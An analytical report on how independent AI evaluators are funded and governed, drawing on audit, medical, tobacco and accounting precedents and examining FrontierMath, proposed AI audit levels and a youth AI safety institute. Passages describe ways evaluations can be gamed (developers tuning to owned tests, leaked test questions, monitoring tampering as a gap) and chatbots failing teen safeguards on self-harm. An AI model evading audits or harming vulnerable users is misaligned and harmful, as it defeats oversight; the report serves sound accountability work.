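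For AI evaluators, *F* includes access as well as money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, so evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead developers to deny them access to the next model. That pressure can remain even if a donor pays an evaluator's whole budget. The chance of detection is also low because, according to the paper, confidential contracts and missing details of method make many results nearly impossible for anyone else to verify.

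Reputation gives an evaluator paid by the developer a reason to be honest. A developer that hires an evaluator to convince sceptics needs one they believe, so a reputation for honesty is worth money. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat's old system, where auditors with a better reputation for accuracy could charge more. This wasn't enough to make auditing honest overall, because most factories wanted a certificate for the regulator's files and didn't need to convince anyone.

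### Bias without false data

Gujarat's auditors made up numbers, but sponsors can also influence researchers who report every number correctly. The largest body of evidence on this comes from medicine. Cochrane's review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers drew on more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

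| What favoured the sponsor's product | Ratio, company-sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results on whether it works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |

If 60 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of 100 company-sponsored studies did. The result on harms matters most for this subject, but it is too uncertain to use. Company-sponsored studies could be less likely than independent ones to report reassuring results on harms, or almost three times as likely.

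The usual quality checks didn't explain the gap. Company-sponsored studies randomized and followed up patients about as well as other studies did, and they were better at hiding from participants and staff who got which treatment. The bias could come from choices these checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of its rival.

Company-sponsored trials may also get better results because companies mostly pay for trials of products that already look promising, which would succeed more often whoever paid. Nobody assigned sponsors at random, so the review's conclusion that sponsorship "leads to" better results is stronger than its data allow. But the choice of promising products can't easily explain another of the review's findings, that the conclusions of company-sponsored studies matched their own results less often.

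Research on credit ratings largely avoids this problem, because two agencies can rate the same company. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

More recent medical figures are consistent with Cochrane's. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The figures don't include trials without industry funding, so they can't show what fully independent trials would have found.

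A developer could get a favorable result from even an honest and careful AI evaluator by limiting what the contract covers. If the contract covered only single messages that state a problem outright, the chatbot would probably do fairly well, as all four chatbots did on such messages in Common Sense Media's 2025 assessment. Those chatbots did badly in long conversations, which the evaluator would not test under that contract.

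### Tobacco research and Enron

The tobacco industry used research funding to influence which questions scientists asked. In 1954 the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies and a public relations executive, John W. Hill, founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded the executives to support science rather than shun it, and to use it to sow doubt about the link between smoking and disease. Funding scientists who already doubted the link, or who were studying other causes of the same illnesses, could make the question look open without anyone faking a result.

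The council lasted more than four decades. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts that a 1998 legal settlement ordered its dissolution and a 2006 court ruling barred American tobacco companies from recreating it. Findings on newer products still seem to vary with who funds the research. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes. Of the studies whose authors had no financial conflict of interest, 95% found potential harm, compared with 8% of those the tobacco industry had funded. Researchers in the two groups may have studied different questions, which would itself be a way for funding to influence the evidence.

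The council was a joint body of competing companies. Pooling money stops one company from punishing an evaluator, but it doesn't remove an interest that all the companies share. No cigarette maker wanted proof that cigarettes cause cancer, just as no chatbot developer would welcome proof that chatbots in general make teenagers lonelier. The Health Effects Institute also takes money from a whole industry, but a regulator pays too, and neither the industry nor the regulator picks the studies.

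*F* can become very large when an auditor also sells its client other services. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud when they appeared. An honest audit would have risked both the consulting work and the audit fee. *L* turned out to be the entire firm, which didn't survive the scandal, but its partners must have thought detection unlikely.

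Congress responded in 2002 with a law that restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients and created a board to oversee auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. An AI evaluator would have the same conflict of interest as Andersen if it tested a chatbot and then sold the developer help with fixing it.

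### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Late disclosure can damage trust in an AI test even if nobody has tampered with it. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Because the problems had never been online, developers seemed unable to train their models on the answers. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25% of them. Other leading models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

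OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of the FrontierMath paper, released on the day o3 was announced. In January 2025, the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

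Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied under the post: "We made a mistake in not being more transparent about OpenAI's involvement." He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming the funder, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising as a separate check. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results without asking, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch AI also said the contract had not stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Besiroglu said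 Epoch AI had told some of them this without naming the company, so the two accounts are consistent if the contract let Epoch AI mention a company but not name it.

In its defence, Epoch AI had approached several other possible funders, and OpenAI couldn't block its results. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start work, and to disclose sponsors publicly. These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought o3's score was genuine, but he said Epoch AI had not yet verified it independently.

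The 50 reserved problems could reveal only a large discrepancy. If a model solves 25% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a true rate from 13% to 37%.

A developer that owns a test can also gain from it without training on it. If OpenAI owned a set of self-harm conversations, it could run every trial version of a chatbot on them and release the version with the best score. Some of that version's advantage would come from luck or quirks of those conversations, so the score would improve more than the chatbot's treatment of real users. OpenAI's competitors, who couldn't see the conversations, would look worse by comparison. An evaluator that accepts a developer's money can avoid this by keeping ownership of its test, and it can publish the contract before the results.

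### Seven ways to pay

Whoever funds an evaluator can withdraw the money. Funders differ in whether they have a stake in a particular finding, and in which harms they have a reason to study.

| Who pays | Who could stop paying after an unwelcome finding | What might go unstudied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company under examination | The company | Anything it would rather not know |
| Philanthropists | The donor | Harms the donor doesn't care about |
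| Subscribers | Thousands of readers, few of whom have a stake in the result | Systems people don't buy for themselves, such as hiring software |
| Insurers | The insurers, who mostly want accurate estimates of risk | Harms that never lead to a claim |
| Government | Ministers or the legislature | The government's own use of AI |
| A compulsory levy on companies | The legislature, or whoever sets the rate | Depends on who controls the spending |
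| A voluntary pooled fund | Any large contributor, or all of them together | Harms common to the whole industry |

Brundage and colleagues report that most AI assessors today rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because it would reward accuracy over pleasing the client. But they don't recommend any one model, because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform. Their caution is reasonable, since the Gujarat experiment tested one package in one industry for two years. Its auditors also measured things that a second team could measure again a few days later, while a developer may have changed a chatbot by then.

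Combining funding sources can also reduce an evaluator's dependence on any one of them. An evaluator with three equal funders from different rows of the table would lose a third of its income, rather than all of it, by offending one of them.

### A fund paid for by AI companies

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate this would raise about $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion.

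The multiplication is right:

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

But the rule counts only spending related to general-purpose AI, while the example appears to use the companies' entire capital spending, which can include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Under the rule, a company with $100 billion in capital spending would owe $20 million if 40% of it went on general-purpose AI. A developer that rents its computers would owe little, however many people used its chatbot, because rent isn't capital spending. The fund would also shrink if companies stopped building data centres, even if the number of users kept growing. A charge based on revenue or users would follow the possible harm more closely.

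Even the smaller amounts would pay for a lot of research. The cohort study described earlier would have two groups of about 7,700 people. Paying each participant $100 a year for five years would cost about $7.7 million. One company's minimum contribution of $10 million would cover those payments, but not the cost of staff. Five companies contributing $10 million to $50 million each would raise $50 million to $250 million. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding at £66 million.

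The proposal would reduce *F*, since a company couldn't dismiss an assessor whose report it disliked. Koivula and Tlaie also want to rotate assessors who work with a single company, and to give them a protected way to report interference. They don't propose random repeat measurements like Gujarat's. If a repeat test costs as much as the original, rechecking 20% of the work would take about $8 million of a $50 million budget, which seems reasonable for checking the quality of the rest.

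Control of the fund is a harder problem. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society. But they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, should bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. Founders usually have a say in the rules and the first appointments. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to have a track record in red teaming and strong security practices, which would suit security testers better than researchers who study teenagers over five years. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety policies and might be eligible for the fund's money.

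A voluntary fund could also become an argument against regulation. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company. The document showed that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements with governments didn't work, and promoted them partly to prevent effective laws. AI companies might have better motives, but a legislature wouldn't have to judge them if it made payment compulsory and appointed the fund's board itself. No company could then leave after a bad report. But companies would still lobby over the rate, and the fund would be more exposed to politics, which is how the US Office of Technology Assessment lost its budget.

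### Donors have interests too

Philanthropic donors can have a financial interest in an AI evaluator's results, even though a foundation usually has no product under test. Many people with money to give to AI research made it in technology or still invest there. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for the pilot version of FrontierMath before OpenAI paid for the rest. Such donors may understand the subject better than other willing funders, but an evaluator should disclose their investments as well as their names.

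Donors can also bias evaluators towards finding harm. A foundation worried about chatbots and children will more readily renew a grant for work that uncovered a danger than for work that found little. In the model, *F* would then be the cost of an honest report that a product is safe. Evaluators can guard against this as medical researchers do, by registering a study in advance and publishing the results whatever they are. The donor can help by committing the money for the whole study at the start.

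Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support for AI assessment unpredictable and too small. Unpredictable funding is most damaging to studies that measure harm to people, because a cohort study that loses its funding after two years can't measure effects in the fifth. A foundation can change its priorities in private, and the evaluator may learn of it only when the next grant doesn't arrive.

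## Which rules other than funding make an evaluator credible?

An evaluator with secure funding can still publish unreliable findings. For example, a developer may have chosen the questions, or the lead tester may hope to work for that developer. Older institutions have rules against most of these problems, and each rule is easiest to judge by the failure it prevents.

### Who runs the evaluator and picks its targets

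Whoever appoints an evaluator's board can indirectly influence its reports, because the board hires the director and the director hires everyone else. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) limits this power by requiring its government and industry sponsors to agree on board members. Staggered terms also limit it. If one of five members leaves each year, a new appointer who can't dismiss members early needs three years to choose a majority.

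An evaluator is more credible if it chooses what to test, because a developer that makes the choice can get a report that is accurate but covers only its safest product. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the freedom to choose which risks to test as one source of an evaluator's legitimacy. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, describes outside assessments that its member companies arrange "where appropriate". Evaluators can misuse their freedom by testing a company they dislike every year. They can guard against this by publishing a selection rule, such as testing every chatbot with more than a million users under 18.

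### Fixing methods in advance

Registering the main measure and the scoring rules before a test prevents an evaluator from presenting a chance result as its main finding. Suppose a team compares two equally safe chatbots on 20 measures, and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't real. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one shows a false difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A team that published only that comparison would mislead people, even if all its data were real.

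Brundage and colleagues recommend such registration in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but they also want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected. An evaluator can do both by labeling the unexpected finding as unplanned and checking it on new conversations.

Registering test questions is harder when they have to stay secret. An evaluator can instead publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the file of questions. Nobody can work out the questions from the code, but changing even one word would produce a different code. When the evaluator releases the file, anyone can confirm that it is the original.

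### Publishing, replying and correcting

Nielsen's involvement didn't get the results of Meta's Project Mercury published. An evaluator can avoid that position by insisting on a contract that lets it publish by a fixed date, whatever it finds. The exact wording matters because permission to publish can be narrow. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI let outside evaluators publish without its approval after a model's release, provided they had independently tested the released version. That permission allows little beyond what any customer could do, and it doesn't help an evaluator who found something worse in an early version.

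The company should still see a draft, because it may notice a mistake like the one in Consumer Reports' car seat tests. But a company with unlimited time to reply could delay a report until the product had changed. The evaluator could set a deadline, perhaps two weeks, for the company to point out factual errors and trade secrets. The evaluator would then decide what to change and publish the company's remaining objections with the report. If they disagreed about what was confidential, an arbitrator could decide.

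Some errors will survive this process. To avoid a delay like Stiftung Warentest's over its smoke detector rating, an evaluator could promise to answer documented complaints within a month, have someone outside the original team check them, and list every correction beside the report.

### Staff, campaigns and interference

An evaluator's employees may own shares in a company they evaluate or be married to someone who works there. Such interests can give them a reason to favour the company but don't appear in the evaluator's accounts. Disclosing these interests lets readers take them into account but doesn't remove them, so people with a large stake in a company should take no part in evaluating it.

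Waiting periods are meant to limit bias when people move between developers and evaluators. A tester who has just left a developer may favor former colleagues or hold a grudge against them. One who expects to join a developer next month has a reason not to criticize it. But waiting periods make hiring harder, because developers employ many of the people who understand these systems best, and few would accept a year's ban on going back unless the evaluator paid them for it.

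If an evaluator also campaigns, readers may wonder whether it would have published a study that found no harm. HEI stays out of policy for this reason, but an evaluator that studies children's chatbots has to say more than HEI does, because parents want to know whether to delete the app. It could give that advice and leave campaigns for particular laws to others. A group that both evaluates and campaigns, such as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, could at least keep its campaigners out of the scoring.

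Interference may leave no trace in a report. If a director removes a finding after a call from a donor, only the staff will know. They need to be able to report it to someone the director doesn't control, such as a named board member, and they need a contract that forbids the director from punishing them for doing so.

Working inside a developer's offices can also make evaluators less independent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) includes company-managed devices and activity logs among possible security measures, but warns that excessive company control over evaluators' notes could undermine their independence. An evaluator with only a company laptop would have to report any interference by the company on a machine the company could read. The paper also suggests rotating evaluators, since people who work beside the same engineers for years may become less critical of them.

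### A proposed audit system for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose an audit system for the leading AI developers that combines many of these rules. Auditors would use confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security, and would compare its practices with outside standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or AI-assisted self-harm.

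Under the paper's proposal, lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. Banning shares for the whole team might leave too few auditors, because many AI experts hold shares from earlier jobs and can't easily sell them while the company is private. The paper also proposes waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, with a similar exception that would let someone who had recently left a developer do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor from elsewhere. The lead auditor could then simply approve that person's conclusions, which is one reason the paper suggests making lead auditors sign their findings.

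Auditors would also have to avoid depending on one client. Accounting rules typically use a threshold of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least ten to stay within 10%, and there may not be ten leading AI developers willing to hire the same firm. Brundage and colleagues therefore think that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other work.

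Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. If a flawed product has a 20% chance of getting a clean report from any one auditor, a company that quietly hires five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one. Standard contracts would prevent this only if companies also had to name every auditor they hired, which developers don't always do today.

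The paper grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a system, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
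| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to internals, detailed safety documents and staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice, by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

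An audit's level describes how sure the auditors are of their conclusion, so auditors in a level 3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

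The levels are less useful for judging evidence of harm to people. They measure how much auditors can see inside a company, and the methods listed for them don't include following users over time or comparing them with non-users. Level 4 auditors could confirm that a chatbot's safeguards had worked as designed all year without learning whether its teenage users had become more depressed. ProPublica would not have reached level 1, because it had no inside access to the company behind COMPAS, but it showed how the program had scored thousands of defendants. A study of harm needs a separate grade for the quality of its evidence about people.

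Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. They have relevant experience, but they could also gain from a rule that made audits compulsory.

### Auditing the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body to set standards for auditors, accredit them, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious violations. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and asking it to repeat the work, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. Governments would approve the standards, and several of them would share the power to appoint and remove board members. Many board members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

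The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. It is a private non-profit, so it can pay more than the government. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, appoints its five members and approves its budget and standards. By law, no more than two of the five can be certified accountants. Every year the Board inspects audit firms that have more than 100 public companies as clients, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years.

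A compulsory levy on public companies and brokers provides nearly all of the PCAOB's money, and covered most of its budget of about $400 million in 2025. Public companies with a higher stock market value pay more. Companies can't withhold the levy if the Board criticises their auditors. The Board's fines fund scholarships for accounting students, so it doesn't make money by fining firms.

Some critics think the PCAOB is too lenient and secretive. By law, the Board keeps its criticism of a firm's audit quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. In 2023 the Board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. They deliberately pick many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but 46% is still uncomfortably high after two decades of inspections.

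Other critics think the Board duplicates the SEC's work and burdens companies. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to close it and give its duties to the SEC, but the Senate's rules kept the measure out of the final budget law. The Board is also more exposed to politics than its structure suggests. Its members serve staggered five-year terms, but in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must be able to dismiss them without showing good cause. New SEC leaders forced out the Board's chair in 2021 and again in 2025. Sharing the power of dismissal among several governments, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would make such dismissals harder, provided the governments could agree with one another.

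In the Board's worst scandal, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired former Board employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Board's inspectors planned to check. KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for some of those audits. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in its training exams. An AI developer that hired an evaluator's staff could get secret test questions in the same way. A waiting period before such moves would make the questions less useful by the time the person arrived, but it wouldn't stop leaks from people who still worked for the evaluator.

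*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a European body, modeled partly on the PCAOB, that would set rules for evaluators' conduct. The body would also review evaluations by the European Union's AI Office, since a government evaluator can make mistakes too.

### AEF-1 and its critics

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. The non-profit research lab Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their pay can't depend on what they find. The standard also covers their freedom to choose methods and what they should tell readers about limits on access and publication.

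In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these rules leave large gaps. He imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and leaves to evaluate the company with money from their father's charity. During the evaluation, she offers him a much better-paid job. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that its rules on family and friends are weak. He also objects that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that an evaluator owned by a competitor only has to disclose this.

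The point about job offers is hard to answer, because a checklist could easily include a question about them. Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 can't stop evaluators from worrying about their future access. That is true, but no rule that evaluators write for themselves could, since developers control access. Gaps in the rules don't show that any evaluator has favoured a company.

The Forum went further on ownership in September 2026, in a letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators that have full editorial control, are not owned or governed by leading AI companies, and have no other significant business with them. The letter also calls for companies to bring in several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree.

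The Forum's letter has stronger rules on publication than *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper, by Brundage and colleagues, would let the company publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it was fair, while the full report went to the board, senior executives and sometimes regulators. The paper is stronger than the letter on job moves, because it includes waiting periods, and on enforcement, because a checklist alone carries no penalty for ignoring it.

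The Center for Democracy & Technology puts more emphasis on whether the tests work. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accompanies a separate list of eight factors it considers necessary for effective assessment. The Center agrees that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise, but warns that tests often don't measure what assessors intend and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most. An evaluator could therefore follow every rule on conflicts of interest and still use a test whose results don't help parents.

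The three positions all call for limiting conflicts of interest in outside assessment, but they aren't independent of each other. At least 11 of the 26 people who wrote AEF-1 also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. The Center belongs to the Forum, though Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that twelve Forum members mostly share a circle of funders and staff, and names the Center as an exception.

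### Should affected people help to choose and judge?

People who have been close to a harm often know things that specialists miss. For example, a psychiatrist writing a scoring rubric may not know which words teenagers use for self-harm. People close to a harm may also disagree with specialists about whether to prioritise a rare cause of death over a common cause of lost sleep, and statistics can't settle that question. If specialists make all these choices, they will probably favour problems that they and their funders already know about. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that people from poorer regions of the world are under-represented both as evaluators and in what evaluation frameworks cover.

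The objection is that affected people have a stake in the result. A mother who believes that a chatbot caused her son's death will find it hard to score transcripts impartially, and the developer could use her role to dismiss the whole study. The people who come forward may also be unrepresentative, like the people who donated chat logs to Moore and colleagues. Campaign groups can speak for those who don't come forward, but they have their own aims.

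Evaluators can let people with a stake in the results make some decisions but not others, as HEI does with its sponsors. This is better than excluding affected people, which wouldn't make an evaluation neutral because many of the available experts have worked for developers or hope to. Affected people could have a larger role than HEI's sponsors because they don't pay for the work. They could help decide which harms to prioritize and what counts as a failure, as long as they did so before testing began.

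Affected people could also score replies without being told which company's chatbot wrote each one. If teenagers marked 30% of the replies as harmful and clinicians marked 15%, the evaluator should publish both figures and find out why they differ. Affected people would be as entitled as any statistician to judge whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable, but they shouldn't be able to change the measured rate.

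### Does accreditation raise quality or shut out critics?

Readers can't easily tell a careful evaluator from a careless one, and accreditation could make that distinction for them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes current checks on AI as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and reports the argument that professional standards would help. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements for specialists. People without the certificate could still do limited technical work on an audit.

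Accreditation doesn't guarantee honest work, as Gujarat's certified pollution auditors showed. For AI, UK AISI thinks the science is too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe. If so, an accreditor would also struggle to decide who is competent to make that judgement.

Small groups have more to lose from a badly designed accreditation scheme. If accreditation cost $60,000 a year in fees and paperwork, it would take 1% of a $6 million budget but 20% of a $300,000 one. Established evaluators would probably help write the entry rules, and they might mistake their own methods for the only good ones. The specialisms Brundage and colleagues suggest include cybersecurity and biosecurity, but not child psychology, epidemiology or discrimination. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to provide both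 accreditation and funding. A critical group that this body turned down could lose both its official standing and its income.

Requiring accreditation for only some work would remove much of this risk. Accreditation makes sense for auditors who handle confidential data or whose conclusions have legal force, because a careless one could leak users' conversations or wrongly clear a dangerous product. Anyone should remain free to test a public product and publish the results. Developers would no doubt point out that these critics lacked accreditation, so courts and regulators would need to judge them by their methods instead.

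An accreditor should also test applicants' skill directly. Medical laboratories, for example, regularly receive test samples whose correct results the test organiser already knows. An AI accreditor could build a chatbot with 20 planted faults, then count how many each applicant found and how many false alarms it raised. A three-person group with good testers could pass without a compliance department.

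## How are today's AI evaluation bodies funded and governed?

Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute on May 5, 2026, to test AI products that children use, publish the results and set safety standards for those products. The Institute's budget is $20 million a year, probably the largest of any non-profit that studies everyday harm from AI. Some of that money comes from companies whose products it tests, and its parent organisation lobbies for laws about those products. Other evaluators avoid one or both of these conflicts of interest, but doing so involves trade-offs.

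### Who runs the Youth AI Safety Institute

The Institute operates under Common Sense Media and has no governing board of its own. In the launch announcement, Common Sense Media (2026) named a board of advisers from medicine, education and technology, including Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, and John Giannandrea, who ran search and AI at Google and later AI at Apple. Vivek Murthy, a former US surgeon general, now chairs the advisers and is also a director of Common Sense Media. The advisers can object to a decision, but Common Sense Media's directors presumably make the final decisions on the Institute's budget and senior staff.

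Current employees and affiliates of funders or partner organisations can't be advisers. That rule is stricter than disclosure alone, but as announced it doesn't mention past jobs or shares, so someone could become an adviser days after leaving Anthropic. It also doesn't cover companies that the Institute tests but that don't fund it, such as Google. Giannandrea's years at Google don't seem to have helped the company, since in July the Institute gave its worst rating to the AI features in Google's search engine.

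Robbie Torney, who ran AI assessments at Common Sense Media before the launch, runs the Institute's standards and tests. In May the Institute was still looking for its first executive director. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, named Bruce Reed as the Institute's leader. Reed is Common Sense Media's head of AI and was President Biden's deputy chief of staff.

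### The Institute's funders

The Youth AI Safety Institute divides its funders into philanthropic and "industry-related" groups. At launch, the philanthropic group consisted of the Walton Family Foundation and five wealthy investors, including Jim Coulter of the investment firm TPG and the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones. The industry-related group was Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The current list, in the Institute's *We're crash-testing AI*, adds the Bezos Family Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and others.

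The groups are less distinct than their labels imply. The Bezos family's fortune comes from Amazon, which sells AI products and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Professional investors may also own parts of AI companies, but the list doesn't include their holdings.

The list also gives no amounts, which matter more than the names. If Anthropic gave $500,000 a year, the Institute could easily absorb the loss of that money, but at $5 million, Anthropic could cut the budget by a quarter if the Institute angered it. The Institute could show how much it depends on each funder by publishing each contribution and how long the funder has committed to pay it.

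The Institute acknowledges that some of its funders make products it tests. It promises that it alone is responsible for its standards, research and evaluations, and that it has complete editorial independence. When Geoffrey Fowler left newspapers to become the Institute's first new employee, he wrote in *What is AI doing to our kids?* that the companies "get no say over what we publish".

The technology writer John Gruber wished Fowler luck but said he was sceptical about "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors" (Gruber, 2026). Fowler had already partly answered this concern by pointing out that he criticised Amazon at *The Washington Post* while Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owned the paper. That is good evidence about Fowler but weaker evidence about the organisation, because an owner can leave one writer alone and still influence other decisions. Bezos, for example, stopped the *Post*'s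 editorial board from endorsing a presidential candidate in 2024.

Reed answered the same criticism mostly by pointing to Common Sense Media's reputation. He told Hendrix that it had spent 20 years earning its independence, that companies "yelled at" it all the time over its ratings, and that parents wanted a straight answer. He said it would be great if government did this work, but the current government was "not in the mood". A reputation with parents gives an evaluator a reason to stay independent, and having several funders is safer than having a single client. But both would work better alongside a contract that stops a funder from withdrawing money partway through a study.

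The Institute compares itself to a crash-test laboratory, but insurers pay for crash tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI are in the position of the carmakers. Unlike the Health Effects Institute, it also has no funder with opposing interests. A health insurer or a group of school districts could fill that role, since either might have to deal with children harmed by a chatbot.

### Ratings and research so far

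The table lists the best-known product ratings alongside the funders. Common Sense Media issued all of these ratings except the one for Google Search before the Institute launched.

| Product | Does its maker fund the Institute? | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes | Moderate risk |
| ChatGPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes, through the OpenAI Foundation | High risk |
| Gemini for schools (Google) | No | High risk |
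| AI features in Google Search | No | Unacceptable risk |
| Grok (xAI) | No | Unacceptable risk |

Common Sense Media gave its best rating to a funder's product, and neither funder's product got the worst. Five ratings are too few to show whether funding influenced them. If it made no difference, a funder's product would still come top two times in five. Claude's rating dates from March 2026, before Anthropic's funding became public, though Anthropic and Common Sense Media may already have been talking. In 2025, Common Sense Media's testers also found Claude better than its rivals at connecting scattered signs of mental illness. A team with no industry money could check the ratings by testing the same products without knowing how they were rated.

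The strongest evidence of the Institute's independence is its October 2026 assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, a product of OpenAI, whose controlling foundation helps fund the Institute. *US watchdog warns about ChatGPT for teens* (Pedro, 2026) describes the product as a set of protections, including parental controls and break reminders, for accounts whose users are, or appear to be, 13 to 17. KQED's *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards* reports that most of the safeguards failed. The chatbot talked to teenagers like a friend and didn't alert parents when users discussed self-harm or suicide. The result was embarrassing for OpenAI, which had introduced the protections only two months earlier.

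One harsh report doesn't rule out subtler influence, such as postponing tests of a funder's next product. The Institute could guard against that by publishing a rule for choosing products. Its stated aim of consistently testing dozens of the most widely used products would come close to such a rule if the Institute also specified how it measures use.

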